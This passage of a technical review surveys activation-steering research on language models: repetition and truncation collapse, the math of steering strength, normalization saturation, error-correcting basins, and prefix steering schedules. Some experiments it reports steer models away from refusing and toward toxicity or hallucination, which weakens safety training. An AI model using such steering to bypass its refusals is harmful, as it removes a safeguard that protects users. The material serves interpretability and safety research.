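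The threshold also depended on the behavior. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sentiment steering at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 left the summaries about as close to the reference summaries as before. With the toxicity vector, quality dropped sharply above 1, but the text became toxic only at 2 and beyond, so strengths between 1 and 2 damaged the text without making it toxic. Braun and colleagues attribute this resistance to steering to safety training. When a prompt also asked for toxicity, moderate strengths could produce toxic text without a complete breakdown.

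*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, focuses on collapse. It applies Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the mean-difference method of Panickssery and colleagues, to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in open-ended generation, for seven behaviors relevant to alignment. It divides the failures into repetition collapse and truncation collapse and sets a numerical criterion for each. Certain conditions trigger collapse abruptly. Some behaviors are more vulnerable than others, and steering a behavior in one direction can be riskier than steering it in the other. The study concludes that steering strength alone does not determine collapse.

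*Model vs. User* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry when steering models between pairs of opposed values in multi-turn conversations. When CAA steered a Qwen model toward security and away from self-direction, a repetitiveness score rose from 0.09 to about 0.7, whether the simulated user shared that value or held the opposite one. Steering toward self-direction left the score at its baseline. On a second pair of values, the score rose only when steering toward power and away from universalism, to 0.33 and 0.46. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.27 to 0.40 in the four conditions where its coherence fell most. The score never exceeded 0.20 when prompting the models for the same values.

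Raj found the same kind of unevenness in texts that do not end. He tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behavior and direction, Raj chose the steering strength that changed multiple-choice answers most while keeping estimated losses on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks within 3 percentage points. Each model then answered 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviors, with negative, no and positive steering, giving 288 matched triplets of responses in total.

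In 12 of the 288 triplets, one response still had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Those 12 make up about 2 percent of the steered responses, but all came from Llama 3.1 8B and from only two conditions:

| Behavior | Direction of steering | Responses that did not end |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Away from refusing | 7 of 24 |
| Hallucination | Toward making things up | 5 of 24 |

In every other condition, for every model, all responses finished. Raj removed the 12 triplets before grading, so the study's scores for open-ended behavior cover only finished texts.

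Both failing conditions steer against behaviors that developers train into chat models, such as refusing some requests and sticking to facts. Braun and colleagues found something similar for toxicity. Steering against trained behavior may require moving a model further from its usual activations before the behavior changes, which may degrade the text. This explanation fits less easily with the Qwen model's collapse when steered toward security, since developers have no obvious reason to train a model against security.

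The steering strengths in Raj's study had already passed a check for side effects, so such checks reveal little about long texts. Raj also measured perplexity on fixed Wikipedia passages and found an average increase of 6.63 percent. That test uses teacher forcing, so the model never continues its own output and cannot fall into a loop.

Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 toward 50 behaviors, from using double spaces to impersonating Marie Curie, with strengths from 1 to 20. Average coherence was 49.3 out of 100 under steering and about 88 with prompts that asked for the same behavior. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, so they probably understate what steering achieves at a well-chosen strength. Coherence fell steadily as strength increased and approached zero at the highest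 strengths, while the target behavior peaked at moderate strengths. Impersonations of public figures deteriorated earliest, but a few formatting behaviors improved with stronger steering.

The quality of the vector also affects when collapse starts. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples could be applied at larger strengths before the text collapsed. A vector built from few examples contains more noise, and steering amplifies that noise along with the behavior.

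The choice of layer also matters. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered models from English into Chinese and recorded repetition at each layer and steering strength. Strong steering in later layers increasingly produced repetitive text, even when the models kept writing in Chinese. A test that checked only the language would have counted this repetitive Chinese text as a success.

Fluent output can also mean that steering did nothing. In experiments by Macocco and colleagues, steering made base models write about the chosen concept but also made their text much less fluent. The instruction-tuned versions stayed fluent but mostly ignored the concept. Klerings and colleagues count an output as a success only if it shows the target grammar and is not degenerate, which excludes both ineffective steering and broken text. With the best layer and strength, 94 percent of Llama's random sentences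 met both conditions for tense and 66 percent did for aspect (whether an action is completed, ongoing or repeated).

### How repetition reinforces itself

Language models also fall into loops without steering. Chen and Wang trace the research back to Holtzman and colleagues, who in 2020 documented the problem in systems that always pick likely words and proposed top-p sampling as a remedy. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a total probability of p. In 2022, Xu and colleagues measured a self-reinforcement effect, in which a model is more likely to repeat a sentence the more times it has already appeared. The usual explanation is induction heads, parts of the attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

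Chen and Wang extended the measurement to eleven instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated a sentence up to 200 times and recorded the probability q that the model assigned to each next token of the repetition. They report q as log-odds, ln(q/(1−q)), which is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.2 for a probability of 0.9. The log-odds rose steeply over the first few repetitions and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. After 200 repetitions, the typical value ranged from 6 to 18 across models, where 6 corresponds to a probability of 0.9975.

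The probability that a loop repeats once more is the product of these probabilities over all its tokens. If the repeated sentence has 15 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the model completes another copy with probability 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 and adds about six more copies on average before it leaves the loop. If each token's probability rises only slightly, to 0.999, the average grows to about 66 copies, enough to fill a page.

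Some sampling methods can trap the model in a loop. With top-p set to 0.9, a token whose probability reaches 0.9 is the only one the model can sample. If this holds at every position in the loop, the model cannot leave it. Depending on the model, half of the sentences reached this state after 5 to 71 repetitions. Sampling from the full distribution always leaves some chance of escape, but the loop may still continue past any practical length limit.

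Results on collapse therefore depend partly on how researchers choose tokens. Raj always took the most probable token, as did Klerings and colleagues. With that method, a loop becomes endless once its next token is the most probable one at every position. Macocco and colleagues set top-p to 0.6, so a loop becomes endless once its next token has a probability of at least 0.6 at every position. With less restrictive sampling, the same vector at the same strength might produce fewer endless loops and more nonsense.

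Looping also depends on the type of text. Without steering and with the developers' recommended settings, Llama 3.1 8B looped in 7 percent of Chen and Wang's prose tasks and 16 percent of their structured tasks, such as tables and lists. Qwen3-4B looped in 0 percent of the prose tasks and 21 percent of the structured tasks. Researchers therefore need to run the same prompts without steering before they can attribute a loop to steering.

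Steering might push a model into a loop by making the same few words more likely at every step. Suppose "carrot" has just appeared twice, and the unsteered model would write it again at the next opportunity with probability 0.7. A push that multiplies the odds of "carrot" by 7 raises that probability to 0.94, so top-p sampling at 0.9 would always choose it. Each repetition strengthens the tendency to copy, while the push keeps lowering the probability of words that could end the loop. Short loops made up mostly of words tied to the steering vector should be the most likely to form this way, because the push favors more of their tokens. Braun and colleagues and Macocco and colleagues both report loops of this kind.

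The vector could also act directly on the parts of the model that produce repetition. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that traced repetition to particular attention heads and neurons. A steering vector that happens to activate them would encourage copying regardless of the text's topic.

Both explanations remain hypotheses, but Chen and Wang's method could test them with little compute. One forward pass over a repeated sentence gives all the probabilities, and a second pass with the vector added would show whether steering makes them rise faster or higher.

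According to *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, unsteered models loop and their text loses variety because their activations become confined to a small region of the space they could occupy. The paper concludes that rules applied only to tokens or their probabilities cannot reliably prevent this. Chen and Wang's results are evidence against that conclusion for exact loops. When they supplemented an existing repetition penalty with one that grows with each recurrence, the number of loops that reached the length limit fell from 150 to 0 in 1,800 generations. Such a penalty could still miss a gradual loss of variety that involves no exact copies.

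### Whether collapse builds up

If steering ruins a text from its first tokens, the push is too strong, and accumulation isn't needed to explain the damage. Only damage that develops along the text would support a compounding account, and it could develop in two ways. The effects of successive pushes could add up, as in the first-order model with persistence φ, or one push could start a repetition that then strengthens by itself. In the second case, the repetition could keep strengthening after steering stops.

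Longer texts will collapse more often even if nothing accumulates. Suppose every steered token has the same 0.1 percent chance of starting a loop. About 10 percent of texts will then have collapsed after 100 tokens, and 63 percent after 1,000. It would be evidence of accumulation if the chance per token rose with the number of tokens already steered, and rose faster than in an unsteered model. Measuring this requires knowing where each collapse begins. But most of these studies report one score per text, and Raj's test shows only that a response reached the token limit without ending.

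Some damage appears within a few words. Klerings and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B copy the sentence "It is snowing." while steering it toward the past tense. Steering only the token before the verb gave "It was snowing." Steering at every step gave "It was a day", which had lost the meaning by the third word. They also found that late or extended steering could cause topic changes and degenerate text, though this part of their study rests on a handful of examples.

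Macocco and colleagues generated up to 100 tokens per text and found negligible differences in their measures when they extended this to 300. This is evidence against steady deterioration between 100 and 300 tokens, at least on average and at the strengths they used. It does not show what happens within the first 100 tokens or after the first 300. Vitenko's finding that repetition did not increase over long answers is also evidence against steady deterioration, but that method steered only at paragraph breaks.

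The clearest claim that damage accumulates is about multi-turn conversations. *Improving Activation Steering*, a project page for a method that steers inside the attention layers, describes steered entries in the key-value cache as contamination. According to the page, the model reuses these entries in later turns, so a local intervention causes a cumulative loss of coherence. A decline over several turns does support some build-up, but it could happen through either the cache or the generated text.

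*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It measures how sensitively a model's behavior responds to small changes in the steering vector and finds the most sensitive directions. A small component of the CAA vector along these directions causes most of the misbehavior during generation. Removing it barely changes the vector's direction or size in any single pass, yet the corrected vector did better than the original in all 25 conditions tested. This could be because small effects add up over many tokens, or because the model is so sensitive to the component that it does great damage each time despite its small size.

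A steered model can also recover from drift. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model sometimes did, although McKenzie and colleagues saw recoveries in less than 1 percent of responses from each of the other models. The recovering responses had gone off topic and were not stuck in loops, so they are weak evidence about whether a model can leave a loop under the same steering.

In the ICML workshop study *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, applying the vector only to early tokens reduced collapse and preserved the effect on behavior. Steering later tokens must therefore contribute to at least some collapses. Its effects may add to those of earlier steering, or each steered token may carry the same small risk of starting a loop.

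## Why the response to strength rises, saturates and fails

In Bas and Novak's experiments, the target behavior peaked at moderate steering strengths, while coherence kept falling as strength increased. Much of this pattern already appears at a single token, before any steered text has accumulated. The transformer's softmax and its normalization of the residual stream help produce the pattern, since both turn an unbounded input into a bounded output.

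### A theory of one steered token

Taimeskhanov and colleagues work out the effect of strength in a model simple enough for exact proofs. Its vocabulary is divided into separate sets of tokens called concepts, such as lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters, and every context contains tokens from only one concept. A token z follows contexts of its own concept with probability a_z and all other contexts with a lower probability b_z. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because real texts mix concepts, and abstract concepts rarely match a fixed list of words.

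The network has no attention and no stack of layers. Each context has its own vector h, which training can set freely, and a matrix converts h into scores. The theory also assumes perfect training, so the unsteered probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data. The steering vector is the usual difference in means. Adding αv then changes each token's probability from p(z) to:

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

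M(z) is the token's log-odds, which is its average log probability after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. It is above zero for tokens of the target concept and no others. Because the strength α is in the exponent, a token that is ten times as probable after positive contexts as after negative ones has its weight multiplied by 10 at strength 1, 100 at strength 2 and 1,000 at strength 3. Dividing the weights by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

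Suppose that after a gloomy text the next word is "ecstatic" with probability 1 percent, "happy" 5, "fine" 50 and "tired" 44. After a joyful text the figures are 10, 20, 50 and 20. Steering from gloomy to joyful then has these effects on the gloomy text:

| Strength | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "fine" | "tired" | Both joyful words | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 50% | 44% | 6% | 1 |
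| 0.5 | 3% | 11% | 54% | 32% | 14% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 42% | 33% | 21% | 4% | 75% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 73% | 23% | 4% | 0% | 96% | 29 |
| 5 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3,800 |

The last column assumes that the actual next words follow the unsteered probabilities.

The probability of "happy" returns to 5 percent even though it is a joyful word. The rate at which log p_α(z) changes with α is M(z) minus the average of M under the current probabilities, so a token's probability rises only while its log-odds are above average. Stronger steering raises that average, which passes the log-odds of "fine" at a strength of about 0.55 and those of "happy" at about 2. It can never pass those of "ecstatic", which are the highest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in general, every token except those with the highest and lowest log-odds has exactly one peak in probability,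 and that tokens outside the target concept peak before those inside it.

The probability of the target concept as a whole never declines as α increases. It follows an S-shaped curve (a hyperbolic tangent, once the α axis is suitably stretched) and levels off because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The peaks also move with the context. If "ecstatic" started at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, "happy" would peak at a strength of about 2.9. Taimeskhanov and colleagues take this as a reason to adapt the strength to the prompt.

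They measure overall performance by cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. Near α = 0, cross-entropy increases by α²/2 times the variance of M, averaged over contexts. Because the increase has no term proportional to α, weak steering raises cross-entropy very little, but doubling a small strength quadruples the increase. In the example, a strength of 0.1 adds 0.0018 to the cross-entropy and 0.2 adds 0.0072.

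Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. Their conclusion assumes perfect training, where the model's predictions already match the data and can only get worse. A real model's predictions are imperfect, and steering can improve them on a particular task, as cache steering did on several question-answering benchmarks.

The table also shows that damage can continue after the behavior saturates. Increasing the strength from 2 to 3 raises the share of joyful words by 21 percentage points and multiplies perplexity by about seven. Increasing it from 3 to 5 adds only 4 more points but multiplies perplexity by more than 100.

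### How real models compare

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to models with 8 billion, and on twelve concepts, including joy, evil and medicine. They tracked the eight most probable tokens at α = 200. The probabilities of most of these tokens rose and then fell as α increased, while a few kept rising. For joy, the most probable words at that strength included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Steering an early layer more often favored unrelated words.

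The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens dominate at high strength. These were generally the tokens with the most extreme log-odds, but only when the push was at the final layer. The theory leaves out the later layers, which transform a push at a middle layer before it reaches the scores.

The concept's probability in generated text was estimated by sampling 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and having another language model judge whether the concept was present. Most curves of this probability against strength were roughly S-shaped. Some dipped because a hyphen or a period became the most probable token and the text degenerated. In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model steered toward evil, the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from the judge wrongly counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and stricter instructions removed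 most of it.

Under the original instructions, any word linked to the concept counted, even in a sentence that made no sense. A response that stays high at large strengths may therefore come from a jumble of related words.

Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed a U-shape around α = 0, as predicted. At large strengths it leveled off because of normalization, whereas in the simplified model it would keep growing.

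### Saturation from normalization

Before each layer reads the residual stream, the transformer rescales a copy of it to a standard length. Take an activation h of length 1 and a steering vector v of length 1 at right angles to it. The sum h + αv has length √(1+α²). After rescaling to length 1, it has a component α/√(1+α²) along v and 1/√(1+α²) along h:

| α | Steered share | Original share |
|---|---|---|
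| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The squares of the two shares add up to 1. Going from α = 4 to α = 8 adds 0.02 to the steered share and halves the remaining share of the original content. The gain, meaning the extra steered share per unit of extra strength, is 1/(1+α²)^(3/2). It falls from 1 at α = 0 to 0.35 at α = 1 and 0.014 at α = 4. A controller that keeps raising the strength because the behavior still falls short of its setpoint would soon add almost nothing to the steered share.

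A long steering vector also makes it harder for later layers to restore the original content. If the next layer adds a vector of length 0.5, that vector is half as long as the unsteered activation but only about an eighth as long as the steered activation at α = 4.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows, the scores approach those the model would compute from the normalized steering vector alone, because everything the layers add stays bounded while αv does not. In this limit, the prediction no longer depends on the prompt, so cross-entropy levels off. They add αv at every position of the prompt, but the argument still holds when αv is added only at the position that predicts the next token, so it also covers constant steering of generated tokens.

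The paper derives a two-step rule for choosing the steering strength α. The first step finds the largest α at which the probabilities still depend on the prompt and have not collapsed onto a few tokens. The second step searches below that value for the α that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the increase in cross-entropy under a chosen limit.

The α in the table is a relative strength, because h has length 1. In real models, activation length varies greatly. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, found that the average length in Qwen3-1.7B grew from 15.7 at the first layer to 3,016 at the last. A push of length 15.7 therefore has a relative strength of 1 at the first layer and 0.005 at the last. For this reason, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies the push by the current activation's length, as Vitenko's method does,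 and tests relative strengths from 0 to 1. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, the steered share in that range is at most 0.71.

### Direction and length

Adding a vector changes an activation's direction and its length at the same time. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. If an activation has length r and its share along the steering direction is c, reaching a new share γ takes a strength of:

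α = r(γ√(1−c²)/√(1−γ²) − c)

When r = 1 and the target share is 0.7, an activation that starts at c = −0.3 needs a strength of 1.24, one that starts at c = 0 needs 0.98, and one that starts at c = 0.3 needs 0.64. Constant steering applies the same strength to all three, so they end up pointing in different directions.

The direction of the activations encoded the concepts almost entirely. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear classifier for the sentiment of film reviews was 92.5 percent accurate on the full activations and 92.4 percent accurate when all activations were scaled to the same length. A classifier that used only the length was 53.4 percent accurate, close to guessing.

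Aparin and Gaintseva then steered every token to the same share γ while keeping each activation's original length. They measured truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, and separately measured perplexity on Wikipedia passages.

| Steered share γ | Share left for other content | Change in task score (points) | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | +1.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | +6.0 | 1.7 |
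| 0.5 | 0.87 | +6.7 | 8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | +3.5 | 152 |

The task score rises, levels off and then falls, and perplexity grows fastest after the score levels off. The loss of original content seems too small to explain the damage, since at γ = 0.5 that content keeps 87 percent of its length but perplexity is eight times higher. The layers probably also respond badly to the unusually large component along v. A random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of about 0.016 along any given direction.

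Perplexity also depends on the rest of the activation. Rotating it by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), with γ and the length fixed, raised perplexity by a further 22 to 23 percent.

Making the steered activations 20 percent longer reduced the perplexity factor at γ = 0.7 from 152 to 84 and hardly changed the task score. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more capacity for the original content. This explanation is incomplete because normalization rescales the vector before the next layer reads it, so that layer gets practically the same input at either length. But each later layer's addition is smaller relative to the longer stream, so greater length might help by weakening the layers' bad responses to steering. Restoring the original length after ordinary constant steering made little difference, so adding length is not a general remedy.

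### Logistic response curves

Gupta and Shenk measured the response to strength at many layers of seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They steered between short and long time horizons. Some prompts stated the horizon, with phrases such as "this afternoon" or "in five years", and others implied it through an activity, such as developing an estate plan. After each push they ran the remaining layers and had a classifier at the final layer estimate the probability P of a long horizon. They increased the steering coefficient c from 0 to 1 in ten steps and fitted a logistic curve:

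P(c) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(c − c₀)))

Here c₀ is the coefficient at which P reaches one half, and k is the steepness. Across 468 fits, the median R² (the share of variation the curve accounts for) was 0.99999.

| Median | Stated horizon | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness k | 13.4 | 6.8 |
| Half-point c₀ | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| P without steering | 0.017 | 0.057 |
| P at c = 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

P goes from 10 to 90 percent as the coefficient increases by 0.33 when k = 13.4, and by 0.65 when k = 6.8. The steepness roughly tripled from the first quarter of the layers to the last, so a coefficient that produces a gradual change early in the network can produce an almost abrupt one near the end. Gemma2-2B did not fit this pattern. Even without steering, it gave implied horizons a 0.93 probability of being long, so its curve has no half-point to cross.

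The S-shape is partly built into the measurement. The classifier computes a linear score and passes it through a logistic function, so a score that rises in proportion to c always produces a logistic curve. The excellent fits are therefore evidence that the remaining layers transmit the steering effect roughly in proportion, which matters for feedback across layers. They are weaker evidence that the model's behavior saturates, because Gupta and Shenk measured P from activations, not generated text. The coefficient also stopped at 1, and the curves show no failure at high strength.

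### Basins that resist small pushes

Other experiments suggest that the layers partly undo small pushes. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates activations at an early layer, keeping their length constant, and measures the change at the second-to-last layer. When the activations come from ordinary text, small rotations cause little change there. Earlier work called these regions of little change activation plateaus and found them more pronounced when more layers lie between the push and the measurement.

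Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped such regions in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They rotated an activation step by step, passed each version through a block of layers, and measured how fast the output moved. Where the output moves slowly, the layers are bringing neighboring activations closer together, and such a region is called a basin. Natural activations lay in basins, and the output moved fastest about 90 degrees away from them.

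Two natural activations usually had a barrier between them, a region where the layers pull neighboring activations apart. Artificial activations with the same means and covariances tended to share one basin, with no barrier between them. Barrier height alone distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly. After more layers, artificial activations also began to grow in length at the same rate as natural ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as gradual error correction.

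On this account, a weak push leaves the activation in its original basin, where the layers shrink the deviation. A stronger push carries it over the barrier into the basin of another behavior, and a push that is too strong overshoots that basin. Activations along the direction from English to Chinese produced English next tokens in the first basin and Chinese ones in the second.

Finlayson and colleagues made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse to answer "Why is the sky blue?" by pushing only the activations at the first token of its response into the refusal basin. The activations at later tokens also fell in the basin, although they received no push. The single push was stronger than the ones researchers usually apply at every position.

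Finlayson and colleagues then used the basins to choose the strength for each token. Their method searches along the steering direction for the point in the neighboring basin where the output moves most slowly, and sets α to land there. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, as it often does when the output is already Chinese, the method adds nothing. They compared it with fixed strengths on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages:

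| Strength | Chinese next token, Wikipedia | Other language, Wikipedia | Chinese next token, web | Other language, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Chosen from the basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best for each token in hindsight | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. Tuning a fixed strength produced most of the improvement over the untuned vector. The basin method raised the share of Chinese tokens by a further 1 percentage point on Wikipedia and 3 on the web pages, which were not used for tuning. This is modest evidence that strength should depend on where the activation starts, and it concerns only the next token. Even the best strength in hindsight could not make every tokenChinese, mainly because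 some activations came from the middle of an English word.

Basins may conflict less than they seem to with Gupta and Shenk's logistic curves. The curves imply a proportional response, which is inconsistent with layers that shrink small pushes. But the probability near c = 0 is already close to zero, so a somewhat flatter response there would hardly lower R². A graded quantity such as a time horizon may also have weaker barriers than the choice between two languages.

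### From one token to a loop

Most of these measurements concern a single prediction from a given text. In the first-order model of Eshraghi and colleagues, they describe g, the effect of one push, but not the persistence φ. Even if g saturates, the accumulated shift is guaranteed to stay bounded only when φ is below 1. A strength that seems safe for one prediction may therefore still degrade the text over a thousand tokens.

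The theory of steering strength allows a simple calculation of what happens when steered words enter the context. In the example with the gloomy text, a push of strength 1 produces the same probabilities as a joyful text without a push. Once the text has become joyful, the same push starts from those probabilities and produces the ones in the row for strength 2. The probability of joyful words rises from 30 to 75 percent, although the push has not changed. The increase then stops because the theory has only one kind of joyful context. Real text has no such limit, because repetition can reinforce itself.

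A concentrated distribution makes the first repetition more likely. Suppose the model picks each token independently from n equally probable candidates. The chance that the next three tokens repeat the last three is 1/n³, which is 1 in 125,000 with 50 candidates and 1 in 27 with 3. After a few accidental repeats, the self-reinforcement that Chen and Wang measured could keep the loop going.

At extreme strengths, the model can loop without copying earlier text. If the scores no longer depend on the text, the model uses the same probabilities at every step. Always taking the most probable token then repeats one token forever, while sampling produces a disordered list of words related to the vector, like the strings of words Braun and colleagues observed. Loops of whole sentences must arise at lower strengths, because the model can copy a sentence only while its predictions still depend on what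 it has written.

The same reasoning could explain why some texts stop early or never stop, since the end token has log-odds like any other token. If it is a third as probable after the positive contexts as after the negative ones, strength 3 multiplies its weight by 1/27 at every step, and the text may never stop. If it is more probable after the positive contexts, the text may stop early. Researchers could check this by comparing the end token's probability with and without steering at the same points in a text.

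## Steering only at the start, or with decreasing strength

Before the model starts writing, a schedule fixes the steering strength for every token. The simplest schedule keeps the strength constant. Others stop steering after a few tokens or weaken it as the text grows, on the theory that the opening of an answer largely determines the rest and that later steering mostly does harm.

In the formulas below, α₀ is the starting strength and t = 0 is the final prompt token, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. The prefix, linear and exponential schedules come from Zhu and Zhu. The power law comes from *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025). The last two columns use α₀ = 1.

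| Schedule | Strength at token t | At t = 100 | Total over 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | α₀ | 1 | 500 |
| Prefix of k = 5 tokens | α₀ if t < k, otherwise 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Linear decay, K = 500 | α₀ · max(1 − t/K, 0) | 0.8 | 251 |
| Exponential decay, τ = 128 | α₀ · exp(−t/τ) | 0.46 | 126 |
| Power-law decay, ω = 0.5, k = 3 | α₀ / (1 + ωt)ᵏ | 0.000008 | 1.6 |

All five are open loop, because the strength depends only on the position t.

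### Prefix Steering

Prefix Steering, which Zhu and Zhu published in October 2026, applies an ordinary steering vector only to a short span starting at the final prompt token. They tested it on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Three of their five tasks concern the whole answer: refusing harmful requests, responding positively to negative text and responding politely to impolite text. The other two concern the last line of a math solution, which must give the answer in a LaTeX box in one task and in plain text in the other.

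For the first three tasks, they measured capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For the formatting tasks, they used accuracy on MATH-500, the math problems that the model was solving. They steered either by adding the steering vector to the activation or with COAST, which turns the activation to a chosen angle from the steering vector without changing the activation's length.

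Zhu and Zhu used differences in mean activations as steering vectors. For the formatting tasks, they compared activations on 50 problems with and without the formatting instruction. They searched nine layers, from 10 to 90 percent of the model's depth, and four strengths: 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of an activation at that layer. For COAST, they searched five angles from 10 to 90 degrees. They chose the setting with the most target behavior on 50 tuning examples, among those that kept at least 80 percent of the unsteered model's capability score. Prefix and constant steering used the same layer.

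Zhu and Zhu studied span length by steering OLMo 3 7B toward refusal, choosing the strength separately for each span. Steering only a short prefix kept most of the safety gain from constant steering and reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy less. Longer spans made the model slightly safer but lowered accuracy further. Stronger steering partly made up for a shorter span, but strengthening constant steering added little safety and greatly reduced accuracy.

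The pattern was similar across the four models and five tasks. Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control and generally preserved more capability, though constant steering achieved stronger control in some cases. Asking for the behavior in the prompt worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering worked better for safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that prompting is less effective for plain-text answers because models tend to box their math answers by default.

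Experiments on OLMo 3 7B also compared steering only a short prefix (the first few tokens) with linear decay, exponential decay and two adaptive rules that set each token's strength from the model's current state. Several of these alternatives produced more of the target behavior on some tasks, but none consistently beat the short prefixes on both control and capability. Steering only the first token usually preserved the most capability, while steering the first five gave more control but reduced capability somewhat.

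The coarse grid of strengths may have put constant steering at a disadvantage. If its best strength were 0.03, the nearest strengths tested would be 0.01 and 0.1. The capability scores also do not measure fluency collapse directly. The model could write up to 1,024 tokens for an MMLU-Pro question, so a repetitive loop could keep it from answering correctly, but so could an ordinary reasoning mistake.

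### Control that outlasts the pushes

In one example, Zhu and Zhu asked a model for instructions to synthesize a potent opioid and steered it only at the final prompt token. The model's first word was "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. The word "Sorry" in the text is enough to explain the continued refusal, because a model that was never steered would probably also refuse after starting with "Sorry".

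Final-answer formatting is a harder test because the format appears only in the last line, after the model has worked through the problem, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The judge counted a success only if that line had the required form and nothing followed it. Steered prefixes of one and five tokens still controlled the format, long after steering had ended.

The steering could have affected the last line through the cache, or through the text if a solution that begins in plain text tends to end in plain text. Rebuilding the cache halfway through the solution, with steering off, would show which.

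This persistence is hard to fit into the first-order model of Eshraghi and colleagues. With φ = 0.9, only 0.5 percent of a push remains after 50 tokens. For half of it to survive 500 tokens, φ would have to be 0.9986, and constant steering would then build up to about 720 times the effect of one push. If the equation held, a long-lasting effect from one push would be evidence that constant steering can build up to a very large effect.

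The "Sorry" example is better described as a switch. Once the text has become a refusal, it tends to stay one, and further pushes toward refusal change little. The effect of one push can therefore last indefinitely, even though the effects of many pushes don't add up to a huge one. Finlayson and colleagues mapped basins that would behave this way, and also obtained a refusal with one strong push.

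Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model toward other languages, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal style. Steering only the first generation step mostly failed, and it almost never changed the language of the answer. The exceptions were safe and formal answers, which the model tends to give anyway.

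The effect of steering only at the start can get lost. Scalena and colleagues asked the model in English to name two types of desert biomes and steered it toward Italian for the first word, which was "Due", Italian for "two". But "due" is also an English word, and without further steering the model continued with "to the arid climate". Constant steering at the same strength produced a correct Italian sentence, but constant steering at four times that strength produced a nonsensical string of Italian words.

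The results may differ partly because of the size of the push. Scalena and colleagues added up to 4 times a mean difference between activations, while Zhu and Zhu added a vector up to 10 times as long as a whole activation, which is probably a much larger push. The steered behaviors also differ, since a model that has written "Sorry" will go on to refuse, but one that has written a single word in some language may still switch to another.

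### Trading positions for strength

The theory behind Prefix Steering starts by comparing steering with prompting. An instruction added to the end of a prompt gives later tokens more keys and values to attend to. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, editing the last existing token can have exactly the same effect on one attention head's output as adding the instruction.

Suppose the last token has an attention weight of 3, before the softmax divides by the total, and an added instruction token would have a weight of 1. Together they have a weight of 4, and the weighted average of their values is three quarters of the first token's value plus one quarter of the second's. The edit has to give the existing token a weight of 4 and this average value. That is possible if some direction in activation space changes the token's attention weight without changing its value.

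The same edit is also an exact match for any other query that leaves the relevant weight ratios unchanged. For the remaining queries, the error is at most proportional to their distance from the set of exactly matched queries. Longer instructions and more steered tokens add conditions that a query has to meet, so the edit usually matches fewer queries exactly. In 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, the error grew with distance from this set and tended to grow with the number of tokens.

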